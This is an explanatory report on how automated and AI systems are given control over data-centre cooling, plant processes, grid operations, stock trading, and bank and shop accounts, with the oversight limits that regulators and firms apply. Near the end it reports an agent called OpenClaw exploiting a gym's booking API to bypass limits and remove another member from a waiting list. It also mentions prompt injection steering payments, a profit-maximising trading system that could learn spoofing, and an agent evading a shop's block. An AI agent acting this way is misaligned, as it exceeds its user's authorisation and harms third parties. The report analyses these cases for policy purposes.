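In the best-known case, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system in 2016 that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and staff applied them. Staff found this took too much effort and asked whether the system could apply the settings itself. By 2018 it could, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud receive readings from thousands of sensors and predict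 how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions and chooses from those that meet its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checks the instructions against a separate set of constraints before carrying them out. Staff can turn off AI control at any time, which returns the cooling to conventional rules.

Gamble and Gao reported that cooling efficiency gains grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months, even though Google had deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range. These are the company's own figures, measured against its past performance. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Google's earlier claim of a 40% reduction from the recommendation system drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The design also departs from the one that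 CISA and its partners now prefer, because a cloud system regularly sends commands into the plant, so the local check has to provide the protection that a one-way link would give.

Independent researchers have since published firmer evidence. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let a learned controller run the air-cooling units of a working data centre. Reinforcement learning normally means learning by trial and error, which is dangerous on live equipment, so they trained the controller on existing operating records. In 2,000 hours of experiments it saved 14–21% of cooling energy and never violated a safety or operating constraint. This is good evidence of savings but weaker evidence of safety, because by the same 3/*n* rule, 2,000 hours without a violation rule out only violation rates above about one a month.

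Limits outside the model cannot guarantee everything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. The controller could guarantee that it would stay within limits on its own actions, such as a minimum water temperature, but it could only predict whether later sensor readings, such as a room's temperature an hour later, would stay within their limits. A preset limit on commands therefore has to leave a margin for later changes in the building's conditions.

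Even so, correcting a model's actions from outside seems to work better than training it to avoid bad ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research review, describes a method that trained a controller to imitate existing behaviour, then corrected its unsafe actions before they took effect. This led to far fewer overheating violations than including safety in the controller's training reward.

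Learned controllers have also been used for a task more hazardous than cooling. In October 2025, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses chemicals called amines to strip carbon dioxide and toxic hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant and evaluated their reliability. It then introduced them in three phases, an example of staged access, and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. Early results show 10–15% lower amine and steam use, about 5% lower power use and far less manual intervention. Yokogawa, which sells the system, published these figures while the evaluation was still under way. Even so, the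 case shows that a hazardous process does not by itself rule out AI control.

In each of these cases, the AI chooses settings for automation that already works, and the operator can hand the process back to conventional controls. Using AI to control a power grid or water works is harder because shutting one down is itself harmful, whereas a gas plant can shut down safely, though at considerable expense. The losses also fall on customers who had no part in the decision to use AI. Stewart and colleagues conclude that high-consequence actions, such as autonomous protection of the grid, may require fallback and manual modes, while more automation is acceptable for customer energy reports.

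There are exceptions on the grid too. Stewart and colleagues describe a system at the utility Entergy Louisiana that uses smart meter data to predict which transformers are close to failure. It can then reroute power or send out crews, and has reportedly prevented 536 outages. It is hard to tell how much of this depends on the AI controlling the grid, because a crew can also prevent an outage by replacing a failing transformer in time.

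Most newer grid projects give AI an advisory role. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations for its staff. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) presents an agent that operates the analysis tools in a control room and briefs the staff on the results. The US Department of Energy is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

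Utilities would also need better records before they could safely let AI control equipment. An expert interviewed for *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said in October 2026 that most utilities would be unable to tell afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. Lacking such a record is a nuisance after a bad forecast, but it is more serious after a wrong switching command, because the utility would need the record to find the cause and decide whether it was safe to turn the system back on.

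## How do financial markets let algorithms trade without a person approving each order?

Software still rarely controls equipment directly on the power grid, but trading algorithms on stock exchanges typically send orders without a person approving each one. These programs decide, for instance, which shares to buy, when and at what price. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a guide from the EU's markets regulator, describes professional trading without algorithms as the exception. Regulators accept trading without case-by-case approval because firms must put automatic limits between the algorithm and the market.

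### How an order reaches an exchange

In the United States, only registered broker-dealers (brokers for short) can be members of a stock exchange. A hedge fund or a private investor has to trade through one. An order typically takes this route:

1. A person or an algorithm creates an order, for example to buy 10,000 shares at no more than $20 each.
2. The broker's order system receives the order and checks it.
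3. A program called a router splits this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends them to exchanges that have shares on offer.
4. An exchange matches each child order with somebody else's order to sell.
5. The exchange reports the completed trade to the broker.

The broker can check orders before they enter the router, as they leave it, or at both points. Each order carries the broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for all trading under that identifier, including trades by its customers.

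The SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, reported that a fast algorithm could place more than 1,000 orders a second. If a person needed five seconds to approve each one, the broker would need 5,000 people to keep up with a single algorithm, and prices would often have moved before an order was approved. At that speed, a fault can also become expensive before anyone notices it. In the SEC's example, a malfunctioning algorithm repeats an order for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

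Even automatic checks take time, and some brokers let fast-trading customers skip them. These customers sent orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, an arrangement called naked access. The broker might not know what trades a customer was making in its name and could not stop them.

### The US Market Access Rule

The SEC ended naked access in November 2010 by adopting the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5). A broker with access to an exchange must now run automatic checks on orders before they go out. The SEC applied the rule to all customers' orders and to brokers' own trading, because a malfunction can happen in any of them. Some firms had wanted it to cover only naked access.

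The broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed them. The systems must count orders when they are sent rather than when they are executed, because a fast algorithm can build up a huge exposure before anyone has added up the trades. Some strategies cancel most of their orders, so the SEC lets brokers discount open orders based on a reasonable model of how many are likely to be executed. A broker can also split a threshold between exchanges. A customer with a $1 million threshold and access to five exchanges might get $200,000 at each, but the broker then can't raise the limit at one exchange even if the customer hasn't used the limit at another.

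The broker's systems must also reject orders that look like mistakes. A trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 might type 2 shares at $2,000, and comparing the order with the market price would catch the error. The systems must check bursts of orders as well as single ones, and must also catch apparent duplicates. Duplicates are hard to define because a customer may have a good reason to send the same order twice. The SEC therefore expects brokers to consider how each customer usually trades.

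Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use its trading systems. The broker must vet these people and verify their identities, and its systems must block orders for securities that a customer may not trade. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately, but they can check for fraud and manipulation later.

All these controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. A broker may buy the software from an independent company or an exchange, but not from the customer whose orders it will check, and only the broker may decide to change a limit. Some firms objected that sophisticated customers have excellent controls. The SEC replied that customers may add stricter limits but can't substitute their controls for the broker's, because customers would then in effect be policing themselves. It made a narrow exception for customers that are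 registered brokers. They can take over certain compliance checks by written contract if they know the final customer better, but the broker providing access remains responsible.

Finally, the broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Several firms asked to have another officer, such as the head of risk or compliance, sign instead. The SEC refused because it wanted the most senior management to be responsible for checking that the controls work.

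The SEC lets brokers set the numerical limits themselves. Controls only have to be "reasonably designed" for the broker's business, so a broker that serves private investors can choose very different limits from one that serves high-speed traders. This makes the rule easy to apply to new technology, but it also means a broker can wrongly believe it complies.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was such a broker. In 2012, it accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces Knight's failure to Power Peg, router code that the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg sent out child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop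 when the parent order was complete.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new router code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, or order marker, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician installed it on seven servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into millions of child orders, which led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in others. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

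Better controls could have prevented the loss or reduced it at several points:

| When | What went wrong | Missing control | What the control would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter | A retest of the old code | Shown that Power Peg would no longer stop |
| Late July 2012 | A technician missed one server | A check by a second technician | Found the old code before any order reached it |
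| 8:01 to 9:30 a.m., 1 August | Staff ignored 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | A system that treated these emails as alerts | Given staff almost 90 minutes to fix the fault before the market opened |
| First orders after the opening | The router kept buying and selling after it had filled the customers' orders | A comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it | Blocked the excess orders |
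| Soon afterwards | An internal account exceeded its $2 million limit | A link between the limit and the router | Stopped the router automatically |
| The rest of the 45 minutes | Staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading | A procedure for disconnecting a faulty system | Ended the trading sooner |

The $2 million limit stands out because Knight had already set it. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at that limit would have acted within the first second. A threshold for the whole firm would have been higher, but even one of $100 million would have stopped the router in under a minute. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and the same rate of loss on $100 million would be $7 million.

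Human monitoring did little to help. Senior staff noticed the positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. In one attempt at a repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg began to run on those too. Having a person approve each customer order would not have helped either, because all 212 orders were genuine and the error arose later, inside the router.

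The Market Access Rule had applied in full for eight months by then. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it, after an assessment that largely listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The assessment did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he did not notice. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data in live trading and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether others could send erroneous orders too.

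Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss hurt the firm far more than the fine and pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made over half of the trades, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

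### Why limits can replace approval

Knight's experience supports pre-set limits over approval of each order, but only if the limits block orders. Markets are unusually well suited to such limits because software can multiply an order's price by its quantity to calculate how much money is at stake before the order goes out. The harm that opening a valve might do is much harder to calculate in advance. Brokers are also an obvious place for the check, since orders have to pass through them, and they have their own reason to set sensible limits because they may have to cover a customer's losses.

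Markets can rely on automatic limits mainly because blocking an order is usually safe. If a limit stops a good order by mistake, the customer misses a trade, whereas a mistaken shutdown at a power station can leave people without electricity. Still, a low limit will block legitimate orders on busy days, when investors may most need to trade, and a high one will let bigger errors through. A broker can adjust the limit over time by reviewing the orders its systems reject, without having a person approve every order.

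### The EU's rules

EU law imposes similar limits in more detail. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms that use algorithmic trading to have effective risk controls, which are specified in a regulation known as RTS 6. Firms must block orders that are too far from the market price or too large in value or volume, and limit how many messages they send to an exchange. They must also set a maximum number of times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When it reaches that maximum, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on, so a person has to approve each batch of repetitions rather than each order.

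ESMA divides these controls into hard blocks, which are mandatory, and soft blocks, which it strongly recommends. A trader can't override a hard block, even by splitting a large order into smaller ones, and any change to the limit should involve the risk and compliance departments. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who can go ahead after confirming the order. ESMA also expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop, a check that Knight's router lacked.

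Firms must also monitor their algorithms in real time, through both the trader in charge and a risk function that does not report to the trader. If something goes wrong, they can use the kill function, which immediately cancels a firm's unexecuted orders. It can't undo completed trades, so a firm that used it after 45 minutes of trading like Knight's would still own billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares.

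National regulators examined firms' controls in response to a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022. Most firms had controls, but their practices varied and were not always robust. ESMA published its non-binding briefing on 26 February 2026.

### When human involvement still counts as algorithmic trading

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading with "limited or no human intervention". In ESMA's view, this includes any trade where a computer determines a parameter of the order, such as its price, quantity or timing, so the rules apply even if a trader must approve every order afterwards. A program that only picks the exchange does not count, and neither does one that only points out an opportunity to a trader, provided that no algorithm then carries out the trade.

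If a language model recommends a company's shares, but a trader decides the quantity and price and enters the order by hand, this is not algorithmic trading. It becomes algorithmic trading when the model fills in the price and quantity and the trader only clicks to confirm, and the firm then needs the full set of controls. For this reason, Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's commentary on the briefing, warns that even seemingly basic order processing may fall under the rules.

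ESMA's interpretation seems right. An algorithm can still get a price wrong when a trader approves its orders, and keeping the limits in place is little burden. The interpretation also removes an incentive to add a token approval step to avoid the rules.

### Systems that learn or reason

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI. The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, although its list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. ESMA reports that some firms use neural networks, reinforcement learning and generative AI to produce trading signals. Conventional algorithms then turn these signals into orders, often with no person involved. ESMA wants firms to consider the risks of such signals when they set their limits, including the risk that the technology may give different answers to the same input.

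Limits on order size work well with trading algorithms because a cap has the same effect however the order was chosen. ESMA advises firms to write hard limits into the algorithm itself where possible. A neural network has no line of code where a programmer could reliably add such a limit, so the limit has to go in the conventional program that receives the network's signals.

The testing rules are a worse fit. A firm has to test an algorithm before using it and again after every material change. ESMA says that retraining a machine learning component or replacing an outside provider, for example, may call for a retest. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. A system that learned from every trade would therefore need almost constant retesting. A firm will probably have to freeze each version while it is in use and test the next one separately. If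 it rents a model from an AI company, it also needs to know when that company changes the model, because ESMA holds the trading firm fully responsible for algorithms it obtains from others.

ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which is difficult with a model as opaque as a large neural network.

An order can pass every limit and still be a bad one. An AI system that acts on a false rumour might buy $50,000 of worthless shares each day while staying well below its limit. Orders that look normal individually can also be part of a manipulation. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders and cancels them before anyone can accept, to give a false impression of demand. A system trained only to maximise profit might learn to do this without anyone programming it to. Firms have to look for such patterns in their trading records, usually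 after the trades have taken place.

These gaps matter more now that private investors can use AI agents too. In May 2026, the US broker Robinhood announced that it would let customers connect agents to a separate trading account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). An agent can use only the money in that account, which limits the customer's losses. But it can still lose all that money without breaching any threshold under the Market Access Rule, which exists mainly to protect brokers and the market.

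FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has warned that agents may act without approval or go beyond what a user intended, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. FINRA's existing rules are technology-neutral and still apply, according to *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise. It is less clear who has to follow them. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that the law has not settled when a company that enables autonomous trading for private investors counts as a broker, or whether the adviser would be the agent's developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool.

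### When many firms act alike

Each broker's limits apply only to its own orders. If 1,000 firms each sell $10 million of shares in the same minute, they may all be within their limits, but together they sell $10 billion, and no single broker sees the total. The SEC was already worried about how quickly a shock could spread when it adopted the Market Access Rule, after US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes on 6 May 2010 and then recovered.

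AI could make such coincidences more likely if many traders rely on a few similar models. Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of the US House of Representatives, and five colleagues wrote to the SEC to ask whether agents trained on similar data or towards similar goals could produce herding. They also asked whether the SEC had required limits on funding, positions or order sizes. Their letter presents herding as a risk and cites no case in which AI agents caused it.

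Stricter limits for each broker would help only a little, because even small orders add up if enough traders send them at once. Exchanges can halt trading in a share or in the whole market, and brokers' systems must then block orders that would violate the halt. A halt works whatever caused the selling, but it usually comes after prices have fallen sharply. To see the danger earlier, regulators would need to know which firms use the same models. ESMA wants national regulators to check how firms cover AI in the yearly self-assessments that RTS 6 requires, and regulators could use these to collect that information.

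## May a customer let an AI agent use a bank or shop account?

An AI agent that pays a bill or buys shoes works inside the customer's account on the bank's or shop's computers, so it needs two permissions: the customer has to authorise it to act, and the bank or shop has to allow it to use the account. An agent with a saved card can buy shoes the customer never wanted, and a shop can block an agent that is doing what the customer asked. Stock exchange orders go through a broker that is responsible for them, but an agent's payments and purchases usually have no such intermediary.

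EU and UK law covers both permissions for bank accounts. For shops, the second permission is in dispute, most notably in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity.

### How a bank checks that the customer agreed

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which the UK wrote into its own law before leaving the EU, requires strong customer authentication when a customer logs in to a payment account online or makes an electronic payment. The customer must supply at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The two must be independent, so that a thief who gets one does not also get the other. For an online payment, the approval must also apply to a specific amount and payee, and it becomes void if either changes.

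Lawmakers wrote this rule to stop thieves, but it also works as an approval step for agents. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for at most €100, and it puts a €180 pair in the basket. The bank sends a prompt to the customer's phone showing the shop's name and the €180 price. The agent can't provide the customer's fingerprint, so the order waits until the customer responds. However, the prompt doesn't describe the shoes, so a customer who asked for size 42 can easily approve size 45.

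An agent that controls the whole phone weakens the check. If it has the banking password and can read the code the bank texts, it can supply both kinds of evidence, and the bank can't tell it from the customer.

Banks may skip the check in some cases, and these are the main openings for an agent that works unattended. The EU exemptions cover:

- online payments of up to €30, until the customer has made five of them or spent €100 since the last check
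- payees that the customer has put on a trusted list
- repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee
- payments of up to €500 that look low-risk, if the payment provider's fraud rate is low enough

The UK has similar exemptions but sets its own amounts. A shop can also charge a stored card without a new check if the customer authenticated when they first agreed to the arrangement. This suits an agent that reorders groceries from one supermarket, but not one told to buy shoes wherever they are cheapest, because the customer can't approve a payee before it has been chosen. EU lawmakers reached a deal in November 2025 on a regulation that will replace most of PSD2's rules after a transition period.

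### Separate licences for reading an account and paying from it

PSD2 lets a company other than the bank connect to a customer's account, which is known as open banking. The directive treats read access and write access as separate services.

| | Account information | Payment initiation |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent could do | Sort last month's spending | Order a transfer to the landlord |
| What its provider needs | Registration and insurance | Full authorisation, insurance and at least €50,000 of capital |
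| What the customer agrees to | Access to accounts they have chosen | The payment |
| What the provider may not do | Use the data for anything else | Hold the customer's money, or change the amount or payee |

These duties fall on the company behind the agent, whatever model it uses. An AI company that wants its agent to order bank transfers has to get the authorisation itself or work through a firm that has it.

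The directive also largely settles the second permission, because a bank must give access to a licensed provider that has the customer's consent. The bank can refuse only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report any refusal to the regulator. The provider must identify itself to the bank each time it connects. An agent that logs in through the bank's website with the customer's password has no such right to access.

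The UK goes further with variable recurring payments. A customer approves the arrangement once and sets a maximum for each payment and for each period, such as a month. The bank rejects any request that exceeds either maximum. The largest UK banks must offer this for transfers between a customer's own accounts, but its availability for payments to businesses depends on commercial agreements.

### Who loses when the agent buys the wrong thing

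In the EU and UK, who bears the loss from a disputed payment depends on whether the customer consented to it. If they did not, the bank must normally refund the payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank has to prove consent, and a record that somebody used the right credentials is not enough by itself. If the bank did not require strong authentication, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

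This scheme doesn't clearly cover an agent that overspends. A customer who set a limit of €100 can argue that they never consented to pay €180. The bank can reply that the customer gave the agent the means to pay, that the agent's order looked exactly like one from the customer, and that handing a password to an agent breaches the duty to keep credentials safe. PSD2 doesn't mention software agents, so the customer cannot count on a refund.

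US law is clearer and harsher on the customer. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, cover debit cards and bank transfers. They limit a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports a stolen card or code within two business days, and to $500 after that. Customers who ignore a statement for more than 60 days can lose more. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or code to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, if that person is a relative or colleague who spends more than the customer allowed, the customer is fully liable until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

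The customer pays for the expensive shoes whether or not the AI agent counts as a "person". If it does, the customer gave it the card, and if it is only a tool, the customer made the transfer. Liability is less clear in a prompt injection, because a fraudster has in effect steered the payment without ever receiving the card from the customer.

| What happened | EU and UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
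| The customer approved the payment, then noticed the wrong size | Customer, who can usually return the shoes | Customer, unless the shop accepts returns |
| The agent overspent with a login or card that the customer gave it | Unsettled, and depends on consent and negligence | Customer, for a debit card; for a credit card, it depends on the agent's apparent authority |
| The agent exceeded a cap that the bank had agreed to enforce | Bank, which can claim from a payment provider at fault | Depends on the bank's contract |
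| A thief stole the login and went shopping | Bank, apart from a small sum | Bank, apart from $50 or more, depending on how fast the customer reports it |

For ordinary mistakes, the right to return goods matters more than any of these payment rules. Consumers in the EU and UK have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the postage. The right excludes concert tickets, hotel rooms for fixed dates, and goods made to order, so a sensible customer would approve those purchases before the agent makes them. The United States has no general federal equivalent for online shopping.

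### Recording what the customer allowed

Many of these disputes come down to evidence of what the customer told the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which the company published in September 2025 with the backing of more than 60 organisations, is a scheme for recording it. AP2 uses mandates, digital documents that carry a cryptographic signature, so that anyone can detect a later change. In the original version, a purchase made while the customer is away runs roughly as follows:

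1. The customer asks for running shoes in size 42 for at most €100, by Friday. The agent restates the request as it has understood it.
2. The customer checks this wording and signs it on their own device. The result, an intent mandate, contains the conditions, including the spending cap and an expiry date.
3. The agent takes the mandate to shops. A shop that can meet the conditions returns a signed offer with the exact item, price and delivery terms. If the shop thinks the mandate is too vague, it can insist that the customer confirm.
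4. When an offer meets the conditions, the agent completes a cart mandate for that purchase on the customer's behalf. If the customer is present, they sign the cart themselves.
5. A separate payment mandate goes to the card network and the bank that issued the card. It tells them that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present, and the bank can approve the payment, decline it or ask the customer to authenticate.

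If the customer later disputes a €180 charge, the intent mandate shows the €100 cap and the cart shows the price the shop charged. These records are much better evidence than a chat log in the agent company's files. They help less if the customer signed a request for "comfortable" shoes and then finds the shoes uncomfortable.

A signature proves what cap the customer set, but the cap limits spending only if the shop, the card network or the bank rejects a higher price. With a variable recurring payment, the bank enforces the maximum itself but can't check what the agent is buying. AP2 also can't remove the need for strong authentication. EU law requires one amount and one payee. A cart that the customer signs has both, but an intent mandate open to any shop has neither, so in Europe the bank may still send a prompt to the customer's phone at the end of the purchase.

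### Amazon against Perplexity

None of this requires a shop to serve an agent. Under Amazon's terms of service, AI agents must identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop in the customer's logged-in account. Perplexity declined to label its traffic so that Amazon could recognise and block it.

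According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that, within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity of intruding covertly and refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued in November 2025.

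Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the principal US law against hacking. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon argued that its customers could not authorise Perplexity on Amazon's behalf. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to stop its own customers from using AI agents, according to Daily Journal's *Amazon, Perplexity spar over AI agent access in hacking claims*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, were among those that supported Perplexity on appeal in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

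On 9 March 2026, a district judge sided with Amazon and barred Comet from customers' accounts until trial. On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, lifted the ban. The court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes. The assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, which the browser on the customer's computer carries out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

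The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It treated the assistant as a tool, so the customer was the one who accessed Amazon, and Perplexity did not need Amazon's authorisation. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use an AI browser into criminals. It found that a similar California law did not help Amazon either.

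This result is narrow. The same court had earlier held the company Power Ventures liable under the CFAA for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, but it distinguished that case because Perplexity's traffic ran through the customer's machine. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that a court might rule differently on an agent that contacts the shop from its developer's own servers, even if it makes the same purchase for the same customer. That distinction may be a fair reading of a statute against break-ins, but it is a poor basis for deciding which agents a shop should have to tolerate, because where the traffic runs has little to do with how likely the agent is to make a mistake.

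The court also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, which can be effective. In another scraping case, hiQ Labs defeated LinkedIn's CFAA argument on appeal but later lost on breach of contract. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

The customer, however, is the obvious party to a shop's terms. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what Perplexity's victory means for its users, since Amazon might bring claims against them instead. He sees a dilemma. If websites can freely impose contractual barriers, people risk liability for everyday browsing unless they check every site's terms. But Amazon made its wishes clear, and site owners need some power to keep out hostile traffic.

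Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, but the court let it stand on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The August ruling concerned only the temporary ban and the evidence available then, so new facts about how Comet communicates could still revive the hacking claim.

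### Security or rivalry?

Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before it filed the amended complaint. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and collects data from their accounts. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

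The first three objections concern security or privacy. A shop that can't tell an agent from a customer can't restrict one without restricting the other, and a company has the same problem when its agent uses a clerk's login. Stored logins are an attractive target for thieves, wherever they are kept. The complaint about personalised pages is commercial. Amazon sells advertising on those pages, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest shoes bypasses it. Amazon has also tested its own agent, Buy for Me, which makes purchases on other retailers' websites.

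Perplexity argued in a court brief that the ban aimed to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The appeals judges found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing. They were also unimpressed by its evidence of harm, which was that the assistant might not pick the best price or product. A bad deal gives a customer reason to stop using an agent, but it hardly justifies banning the agent for everyone else.

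Amazon compares agents such as Muse to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement before they take orders for it. The comparison is only partly right, because a delivery app sells the restaurant's food to its own customers, while Muse shops in an account the customer already has with Amazon. Muse is more like a person whom a household sends to the shop with its loyalty card.

Still, an Australian case shows that site owners have reason to worry. A man whom ABC News called Andrew used OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, to book his gym classes. The agent found a way around the booking limits and reserved classes months ahead, according to ACS's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the gym's API did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the top of the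 list. Andrew asked it to put the person back, but it couldn't.

Australia's signals and cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) treats the case as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. The reports rest largely on Andrew's account and the agent's messages. If they are accurate, he had authorised the agent to improve his place but not to remove anyone, and the gym had not agreed to either. A third person, who had not chosen to deal with an agent, lost out, and a limit on Andrew's spending would not have prevented this.

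The case offers only limited support for shutting agents out, because any member with some programming skill could have used the same hole, and a rule against agents would have left it open. Agents do make it more likely that somebody finds the hole, since they probe systems quickly and a user may trigger this without meaning any harm. ASD advises online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. It advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review what they do, particularly where other people may be affected.

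A security reason for refusing an agent is less convincing if a narrower restriction would have worked. A shop has a good case for refusing an agent that hides its identity, but a much weaker one for refusing an agent that identifies itself, uses a credential the shop can revoke and asks the customer to confirm each order. However, identification also makes it easy to block a competitor. Open banking deals with this by requiring the provider to identify itself and the bank to give it access. Neither duty exists in retail, so Perplexity had an obvious reason to avoid being recognised, and Amazon had an obvious reason to object.

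Applying the banking rule to shops would have drawbacks. Banks deal only with providers that a regulator has vetted, and nobody vets shopping agents. The rule might also replace one gatekeeper with another. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from the UK's digital regulators (DRCF), describes a risk that users become locked in to one company's agent. If most people shopped through Muse, Meta would have much of the power over sellers that Amazon has now. A duty to admit agents would therefore make most sense for the largest shops, and only for agents that meet a common standard on identity and credentials.

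### What regulators asked for in 2026

The UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators work together on such questions in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November, they sent the Chancellor and three other ministers a letter reporting on their joint work and setting out what they expect of companies that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

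In a letter on personal AI agents, UK regulators wrote that companies should approach them "early and openly" before launch and that some had not, as quoted in Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026). KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* reports that companies must also meet their legal obligations before launch. The letter creates no new duties, but after it a company like Meta can't plausibly claim to have thought that consumer or data protection law did not cover its agent.

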